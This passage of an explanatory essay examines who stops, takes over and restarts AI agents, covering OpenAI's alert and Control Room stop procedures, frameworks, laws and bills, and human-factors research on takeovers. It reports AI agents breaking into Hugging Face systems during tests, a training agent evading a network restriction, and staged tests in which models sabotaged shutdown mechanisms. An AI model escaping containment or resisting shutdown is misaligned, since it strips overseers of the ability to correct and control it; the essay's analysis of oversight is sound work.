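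Google and PagerDuty based their guidance for failures of online services on their own experience, not on controlled comparisons of different handovers. Much of it also applies to agents, because the confusion about who is in charge is between people. But a broken website usually stays broken in the same way while the engineers talk, whereas an agent may still be sending payments, so Priya should stop the agent before she starts briefing Tom.

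### OpenAI's rule for severe alerts

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's on-call staff had linked suspicious activity to one of those tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI tightened its procedures after the break-in.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August contains two 30-minute figures, which are easy to confuse. The first is OpenAI's goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after monitoring software surfaces something concerning in a model's reasoning or actions. The second applies to the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. These alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot "conclusively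 determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes this pausing rule.

In June, on-call staff could leave a test running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new pausing rule, they must pause it unless they have firm evidence that the alert is false. This should help most with unfamiliar behaviour, because nobody has to work out what an agent is doing before stopping it.

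An agent's activity can still continue for an hour after the software flags it, if the alert takes the full 30 minutes to go out and the teams take their full 30 minutes to investigate. In that hour, a payment agent that sends one instruction a minute would send 60 more. The rule also covers only OpenAI's own work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring is compulsory for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all use of the more powerful Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which may be more than many deployers would pay.

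The August report left unresolved what happens if nobody responds to a page and who decides what to do. OpenAI said it was working on a way to end tests automatically if staff did not respond "within a short period of time". Three teams receive the most severe pages, so each could reasonably wait for another to act. OpenAI promised to clarify who has the right to pause or end activity, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told, and approve restoration.

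The decision to stop an agent matters as much as the alert, as an incident on 20 September showed. An agent in training got around a network restriction and sent a question to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours. The article doesn't explain the delay or give the alert's severity. If the alert was in the most severe class and the teams could not rule it out, they should have paused the work about two hours sooner.

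OpenAI has since automated part of the decision. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the work now stops automatically and security staff receive a page if monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet. The article mentions no change to the 30-minute rule, so people presumably still decide about other severe alerts.

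A separate system called Control Room carries out the stops, as *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains. Each research job receives an ID when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with that ID, and Control Room refuses the job's later requests. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to the models. Researchers don't have to build a stop button into each experiment, which matters because they change their code often.

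The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the job. Control Room could not shorten a two-hour discussion about whether to stop it.

Under this arrangement, starting a job is harder than stopping one. A monitoring system can end a job, but starting any research job that uses agents requires an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about its risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. After the July incident, OpenAI also reviewed paused research jobs one by one and kept some paused until they met new security requirements.

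Someone still has to judge whether a job meets these conditions for a restart. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. It doesn't identify who signs off a restart after an incident. A job ID covers only one job, so a researcher might be able to start the same work again under a new ID unless the approver also suspends the safety case.

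### What the public frameworks ask for

Three voluntary frameworks advise organisations on assigning these jobs. The oldest is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for all kinds of AI systems. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes don't match its intended use. They should also assign the responsibilities for doing so and make sure people understand them. Manage 2.4 does not cover returning a system to service.

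The profile from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity adapts NIST's framework to agents and goes into more detail about stopping them. According to Stanford Law School's critique, the profile mainly recommends shutting an agent down automatically when it crosses set thresholds, with a manual shutdown as the last resort, and having people review its work after a certain time without supervision, after a certain number of calls to other software, or when it asks for something outside its remit. The profile also recommends safeguards to keep agents from getting around a shutdown, and cites tests in which models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. The tests were staged, so that isn't the rate to expect from an invoice agent, but they are still a good reason to put the stop control where the agent can't change it, as OpenAI did with Control Room.

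The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is the most useful source on dividing responsibility. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can do and access, then allocate responsibilities among their own managers, technical teams and users, and between themselves and outside suppliers. It also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that organisations check that this oversight still works as reviewers come to trust the agent.

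The three fit together fairly well. A company could take the basic duty from NIST, the triggers for a stop from Berkeley, and the division of work from Singapore, but it would still have to choose the people. For the payment agent, it would have to decide whether the finance director or somebody else approves the restart, who pays the 65 invoices while the agent is off, and who covers for these people in August.

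### What the provider and the deployer can each stop

The provider has its own responders, alerts and reasons for stopping an agent, separate from those of the company that uses it. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early proposal for incident response by AI developers, describes how a provider can restrict particular users, limit how often they use a model, remove a capability, block a type of use or shut the model down after release. Raj reports that OpenAI already has systems for taking down the models it serves to customers.

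The provider can cut the payment agent off from its model, but it normally can't revoke the deployer's bank credentials, cancel an instalment plan or ask the bank about the 15 payments. The deployer can do all of these, and it can also end the agent's program if that program runs on its own machines. However, it can't withdraw the model from other customers whose agents may have the same fault.

Each side also sees things the other misses. A provider can compare activity across many accounts. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse and misbehaviour after a model's release, and counts this wider view as an advantage. A company might dismiss one odd payment as a typing error, while the provider might notice the same oddity at 40 customers. But the provider can't see the company's bank statement or an angry email from a supplier.

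Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the data-archiving company Archive360, told ITPro that the organisation using an agent must be accountable for how it is used. He said a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but a company can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the supplier. This is a sensible way to assign the daily work, because only the deployer can reconcile its own payments. It works less well for a fault inside the model, because the deployer can stop using the model but can't examine or repair it.

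The provider and the deployer therefore need to agree on some arrangements in advance. *Deployment corrections* recommends that developers establish with their customers that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. The deployer also needs a contact at the provider who answers at night, and a promise to be told whether an interruption is a technical fault or a safety stop. Otherwise, the on-call engineer may treat a safety stop as an ordinary outage and wait for the service to come back.

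That could lead to a restart that nobody in the company approved. Programs that call an outside service often keep retrying after a failure. Suppose the provider suspends the model at noon to fix a fault and restores it at three. If the payment agent's program keeps retrying, it will start paying invoices again at three, while the finance director is still waiting for the clerk's report. To leave the restart decision to the finance director, the on-call engineer has to pause the program or withdraw its credentials as soon as the provider cuts off the model, even though the agent already appears to have stopped.

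## What does the law say about who must take over?

A payment agent may also stop because a government has ordered the provider to switch off the model. The company still owes its suppliers money, and the finance director still has to find out when the agent may run again. When reading any law on the subject, it helps to ask who must be able to stop the system, who must take over its work, and who may restart it. Laws and bills about AI contain many provisions on stopping but few on takeover or restart. The rules for self-driving cars and automated share trading are much narrower, but they are far more exact about what happens after a stop.

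### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Most qualify because of their use, such as sorting job applications, judging people's creditworthiness or running safety equipment for the electricity supply. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the payment agent. They would apply if the same company used an agent to screen 200 job applicants. Suppose someone stops that agent when it has rejected 120 people, has 15 more rejection emails waiting to go out and hasn't looked at the other 65 applications.

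Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. For the screening agent, the term ought to mean that the 15 emails stay unsent, but a provider could argue that closing the program cleanly is enough.

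Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. This is the closest the Act comes to naming someone who takes over. If the agent had misread the applications, a recruiter assigned to oversee it could reverse the 120 rejections. But her duty is to oversee the system, and neither article requires her or anyone else to read the remaining 65 applications.

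A deployer must also suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. It must tell the provider and the national authority that supervises the market. Article 26 has no rule for ending the suspension. Presumably the deployer can resume once it no longer has grounds for concern, unless the authority has imposed restrictions. The deployer doesn't need a second person's approval to resume, so a manager who wants a backlog cleared could decide alone.

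Article 73 indirectly restricts restarting a system. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also investigate. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that patched a system and put it back into service before informing the authorities could break this rule.

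Article 93 covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie most AI agents, so it could affect the payment agent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. Article 93 does not require anyone to warn the companies whose agents depend on the model, or set a procedure for bringing a withdrawn model back.

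The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from the same day, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty in Article 73 concerns the same high-risk systems, so it will matter mainly from those dates too. In December 2026, the Commission can therefore have a model withdrawn, but these articles do not yet require an employer to make sure that someone on its staff can stop the screening agent.

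### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a federal power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that they did so a week after an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment.

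The bill would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. The company would also have to offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Such companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the government would not hold a switch of its own. It would order the company to act, in these steps:

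1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary first consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. The Secretary orders action in proportion to the incident, which may range from suspending one account to a complete shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order. It also has to preserve its operating records and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It notifies users as far as practicable and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
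4. Officials check this through an audit, an inspection or the company's data.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If no answer comes, the request has failed. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other breaches.

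The bill gives the Secretary authority to stop a model but doesn't say who has authority to restart it. An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary has no duty to review it once the danger has passed. The company can ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. The company's customers can't use that procedure, so a hospital that depended on the model would have to persuade the company to ask on its behalf.

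The law doesn't require anyone to take over the interrupted work either. When Homeland Security writes the detailed rules, it must consider whether to require milder measures, including moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But it could still decide not to require a backup. Even with a good backup, the payment clerk would still have to find out what happened to the 15 unconfirmed payments.

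The notice to users could help more, because an on-call engineer would learn from it that the stop isn't an ordinary outage. But the company doesn't have to send it until after receiving the order, and may already have cut off the model by then.

The definition of a covered incident also causes difficulties because some of its triggers are very broad. Some are specific, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. But one of the broad triggers is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include an agent that books a table at the wrong restaurant, although an order would still have to be proportionate.

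The definition also excludes events during structured testing, so it may not cover the escape from a test that supporters cite as a reason for the bill. Homeland Security could argue that agents attacking another company's computers have left the test, and OpenAI could reply that the whole episode took place within it. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

An order could also come too late. The Secretary can issue one only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, and companies would have 15 days to report it. Until they do, the government may not know there is anything to stop, unless the incident is already public. At one instruction a minute, the payment agent would have finished all 200 invoices in under four hours.

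The bill had not become law by December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives recorded it as introduced in July, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors could introduce it again.

### Other federal proposals

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September 2026. Gottheimer said in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) that nobody can see the agents in American networks or verify who built them, which makes them harder to stop. The bill would give NIST a year to produce guidelines on monitoring agents continuously, assessing their reliability and keeping tamper-proof logs.

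Such logs would greatly help the payment clerk, but Common Dreams reports that the guidelines would be voluntary. The bill would therefore not require a company to appoint anyone to stop an agent, finish its work or approve a restart. It too will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes a newer proposal for emergency powers, the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on 19 November. The Act would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" and require developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. Bureau of AI objects that the danger standard relies on judgment and has no measurable trigger. A full bill could add one.

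The government can sometimes interrupt access to a model without any such law. About a month before the July break-in, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, Roll Call reports. Export controls regulate what leaves the country, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a malfunctioning agent. But the episode gives companies a reason to plan for a government-ordered stop before Congress passes anything.

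### California's plan for emergency shutdowns

In 2024 California came close to requiring the largest developers to build a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Senate Bill 1047. Senate Bill 53, which he signed the following year, instead requires those developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

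Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to make recommendations on several possible changes to the law. One was a kill switch for the most advanced models, which independent verifiers would check continually. The order did not require any company to build one.

The resulting recommendations go beyond that request and would also let the state order a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. An order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

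According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the developer would have to contain a fault as soon as it found one, and the state would step in only in exceptional cases where the company could not or would not act. Developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud suppliers, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

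California's plan improves on the federal bill in two ways. The state would have to lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, and its emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance. Developers would also have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. These deadlines would make officials more likely to learn of a danger in time to act.

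A company could still be permitted to restart a model before anyone had established what went wrong, since the investigation comes after the shutdown order and the danger may pass simply because the model is off. Someone would have to judge whether restarting the model would bring the danger back. None of these news accounts mentions a duty to keep dependent services running or to finish work that a shutdown interrupts.

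The recommendations have no legal force. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with legislators from January to put the recommendations into law.

### Self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible before and after a handover in cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey with someone in the driver's seat. While the car drives itself, this person is legally the "user-in-charge". She can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, so if it runs a red light, she hasn't committed the offence.

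If the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway, it issues a transition demand, which requires the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. She keeps her immunity until that period ends, then becomes responsible for the driving like any other driver, even if she has been asleep and never touched the wheel.

Under the Act, a car that issues demands that a person take over can be approved only if it makes them noticeable, allows enough time for the person to take control, and can deal safely with someone who doesn't respond, for example by slowing down and stopping. A separate UN standard for automated lane-keeping sets out technical requirements for such a handover.

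No such rules cover an AI agent's approval requests. If the payment agent asks a question on Friday evening and the clerk doesn't answer, no statute sets a moment when the unpaid invoices become her responsibility. The agent's developer has no equivalent duty to ensure that the agent can handle her silence safely. But copying the car rule directly would be unfair, because the clerk may have gone home. The rule works for cars partly because the law can require a fit and qualified person to be in the seat.

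Restarting is less of a problem for a car, because after an ordinary handover the driver can switch the feature back on when conditions allow. If a fault affects a whole model, the minister who authorised the model can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. These rules are still largely untested, because the British government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

### Automated trading

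Since January 2018, an EU regulation known as RTS 6 has required investment firms to be able to stop their trading software. It applies to algorithmic trading, where a computer decides things like when to place an order and at what price.

A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must be able to use the kill functionality themselves or always be able to contact someone who can.

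Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. Suppose an algorithm has bought 10,000 shares and placed orders for another 5,000 when someone uses the kill function. The firm avoids buying the 5,000, but it still owns 10,000 shares whose price may be falling. RTS 6 therefore requires a continuity plan that includes other ways to manage the firm's outstanding orders and positions. The plan must also allow the firm to shut down its software without disrupting the market. RTS 6 doesn't specify which trader must do this work, but the firm must prepare for somebody to do it.

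The regulation also requires firms to reconcile their own trading logs with what exchanges, brokers and others report about their orders and exposure, and to do so in real time where possible. The payment clerk has to do this by hand.

One provision covers who can restart a trading system. A firm must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy automatically. At the limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. That person need not be independent of the trading desk, and the provision doesn't cover a restart after someone has used the kill function. Still, it assigns a specific task to a person, which the AI Act's rule on suspension does not.

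Exact rules suit trading because an exchange records every order and can cancel those that haven't gone through. An AI agent might send an email, change a supplier's address and start a payment within a minute, through three systems that handle cancellations differently or not at all. Lawmakers couldn't apply a single cancel command to all three actions, but they could require deployers to keep a list of each agent's outstanding actions and a plan for dealing with them.

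### Should governments be able to order a stop?

A provider that switches off its model loses revenue and annoys its customers, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on outsiders. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. It would be too late to build shutdown controls once an emergency had begun.

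This is a good argument for making companies maintain and test a way to stop, but a weaker one for letting officials give the order. Before the Hugging Face break-in, even OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test, and outside officials would have known less than they did. The power to order a stop would be most useful when the danger was plain and the provider refused to act, which is the case California has in mind.

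Opponents can point to everything that depends on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns of the consequences for business continuity. If 1,000 companies each had an agent with 15 unconfirmed payments, one shutdown order would leave 15,000 payments to trace on the same day, with every company calling its bank at once. A sudden stop could be more dangerous where a model helps to route ambulances and the staff who used to do it have moved to other jobs.

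That objection applies mainly to abrupt, complete shutdowns. Suspending one account or disabling one capability would not affect most customers, and both the federal bill and California's plan allow for such measures. Milder measures can also fail. Rolling back to an earlier version of the model may not remove the fault, and slowing down an agent that pays forged invoices does not stop the payments.

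Another limit is that stopping a provider's hosted service would not stop copies of the model that other people run. According to Al Bayan, California's own recommendations acknowledge this limit. Stopping the service would still affect the many deployers who have no copy of their own.

Officials could also make a mistake, or use the power to punish a company they dislike. Under the federal bill, a company that petitioned at the last permitted moment could wait a week for the Secretary's answer, with its model off the whole time. Suspending every order during an appeal would be worse, since a dangerous model could keep running for just as long. Giving each order an automatic expiry date would be a better safeguard, because officials would have to justify any extension with new evidence.

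On balance, the case for requiring a working stop control is strong, and the case for giving officials the power to use it is reasonable if that power is narrow and temporary. Neither measure deals with the disruption that a justified stop would cause. To address that, a law would have to require deployers to plan for the loss of their model, as RTS 6 requires trading firms to plan for the loss of their software. Bureau of AI already advises companies to document how to disable each important system and what would break if they did, and then to rehearse disabling it.

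### Who may stop, take over and restart

| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop the system? | Who must take over its work? | Who may restart it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People the deployer assigns to oversight; the deployer must suspend use in some cases | Nobody named; overseers can reverse the system's output | Not specified after a deployer's suspension | In force, but these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
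| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider, at the Commission's request | Nobody named | Not specified | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The company, including on an order from Homeland Security | Nobody named; officials must consider requiring backups | Nobody named; the company can seek reconsideration or go to court | Not law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | No binding duty | No binding duty | No binding duty | Not law |
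| California's recommendations | The developer first, then the state by emergency order | No duty reported | The state lifts its order once the imminent danger has passed; a court may suspend it sooner | Not law |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (UK) | The person in the driver's seat, for a single car; the minister can suspend a model's authorisation | The person in the driver's seat, by the end of the transition period | The driver after an ordinary handover; the minister controls the authorisation | Passed; full operation planned for late 2027 |
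| RTS 6 on algorithmic trading (EU) | The investment firm | The firm, under its continuity plan | A designated employee after one kind of automatic stop; otherwise not specified | Applied since January 2018 |

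## How well do people take over at short notice?

Britain's rules for self-driving cars assume that a driver can take control within a set period, and RTS 6 assumes that traders can manage whatever a stopped algorithm leaves behind. Researchers have tested assumptions like these for more than 40 years, mainly in factories, aircraft and cars. They have studied AI agents much less, so the older work is still the best guide to how the payment clerk would cope if someone suddenly stopped her company's agent.

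### The skills that automation leaves unused

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that the rest includes dealing with things that go wrong. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators increasingly watched automatic controls. An operator who has to take over during a fault needs more skill than usual because the process is behaving strangely, but has had less practice than someone who runs it by hand every day.

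An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long time watching the process instead of controlling it, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. It's then hard for them to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Knowledge fades as well, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn by trying things and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from running plants by hand, which later generations would never have. The payment clerk may remember that one supplier always sends the same bill twice in December, but a clerk who joined after the agent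 arrived would have had no reason to learn this.

Later studies suggest that some skills fade more than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

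Doctors may lose some of their diagnostic skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. In procedures without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors to the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

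Taking over from a payment agent needs almost no dexterity and a lot of diagnosis, so these results are a bad sign for the clerk. One remedy Bainbridge suggested was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them simulator practice if that was impractical. The clerk could easily do the same by processing ten of the 200 invoices herself. She would still need to practise on unusual cases, because ten ordinary invoices wouldn't teach her to recognise a forged one.

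### Losing track of the situation

A skilled person also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system gets no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. In the standard account by the engineer Mica Endsley, it has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. The clerk might notice that 15 payments are unconfirmed, understand that all 15 went to suppliers with recently changed bank details, and predict that the next batch will contain more such payments.

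Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects this awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from built-in rules. Some made the decisions themselves, with or without its advice, while others left more of the work to it, up to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to carry on alone.

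Participants with lower situation awareness made slower decisions after the automation failed, and those who had kept more control over the task stayed more aware. Participants under full automation noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working things out to passively receiving answers. If so, telling people to watch more carefully won't help much.

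In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber described a later experiment with 30 people that looked at which part of a task to automate. Participants benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but when it failed, they recovered less well than those who had been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and slightly improved performance. A company therefore can't judge the effect on takeover from the total amount of automation.

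A clerk who clicks "approve" on payments that already look correct is formally in control, but she receives answers much as the passive participants did. She would probably understand more if she matched a sample of invoices to their orders before seeing the agent's results.

### Taking back the wheel

The largest body of measurements comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times, nearly all from simulators. Takeover time runs from a warning or the appearance of a hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control.

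Average takeover times vary widely. In one experiment, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after seeing a prominent red stop sign. In another, they took 19.8 seconds when the car gave them a 60-second countdown. An earlier review of 25 studies by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found a mean of 2.96 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.96 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster in urgent situations, after a warning they could hear or feel, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. People were slower when using a handheld device or doing another visual task. When an Uber test car was in a fatal crash in 2018, its safety operator had been looking at her phone. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

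Drivers who have more time to take over tend to take longer and drive better afterwards, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), so a short takeover time isn't necessarily a good one. In the studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds available, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. They presumably spent some of the extra time looking around.

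To take over, a driver has to notice the warning, understand the road, choose what to do and then do it. She can grab the wheel before she has understood the road or chosen what to do, so she may be holding it within a second and still not know about the motorcycle in the next lane. In a simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking control.

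Averages also hide the people most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well, and that collisions occur among the outliers. A warning period just long enough for the average driver would end before the slowest drivers had taken control. Simulator results may be optimistic too, since volunteers in a takeover experiment usually expect something to happen.

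UN Regulation No. 157, the international standard for automated lane-keeping, covers what a car must do if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop. It can begin the manoeuvre at once if there is a severe fault. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

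The ten-second minimum is reasonable given the simulator evidence. According to one review cited in the meta-analysis, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten is adequate. Under the regulation, grasping the wheel during a takeover request switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of her gaze. However, a driver who is looking at the road may still not understand what is happening on it.

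The fallback manoeuvre is the more valuable protection because it makes a failed takeover less dangerous. Some danger remains, since a car stopped on a motorway is itself a hazard. A payment agent has a much easier fallback, because it can stop sending payments.

### Air France 447

A crew whose autopilot fails has to keep flying. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. The final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, sets out what followed, with times in UTC:

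1. **02:10:05.** Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. A second later, one co-pilot said he had the controls.
2. **The next 45 seconds.** He pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000 and lost speed.
3. **02:10:51.** A stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to give enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. He mostly kept it up.
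4. **About 02:11:42.** The captain came back. The aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute.
5. **02:14:28.** The recording ended as the aircraft hit the sea. All 228 people on board died.

The co-pilot was at the controls almost immediately, which made this an excellent takeover by the measures used in driving studies. But the crew never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute.

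The stall warning made the situation harder to understand, because the computers treated readings at very low speeds as invalid and silenced it. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The other co-pilot also took control at one point, and the first took it back almost at once without announcing it. Google's rule that an incoming commander must explicitly accept the role is meant to prevent that kind of confusion.

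The BEA found that neither co-pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. This closely fits Bainbridge's warning about rare events that people haven't practised. The accident shows that a quick takeover can fail completely, but a single case can't show how often that happens, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely.

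A clerk under pressure could make a similar mistake with the 15 unconfirmed payments. She could open the bank's website within a minute and start paying the suppliers again, assuming that the unconfirmed payments had not gone through. It would be much safer to ask the bank first, even if that took an hour.

### When many vehicles ask for help at once

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a request to a remote employee, who answers questions or suggests a path but doesn't steer. One employee can therefore help many cars, as long as they don't all need help at the same time.

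On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. According to Waymo's account a few days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the requests arrived in a spike, and the backlog delayed some answers. Cars stood in the road waiting, which added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

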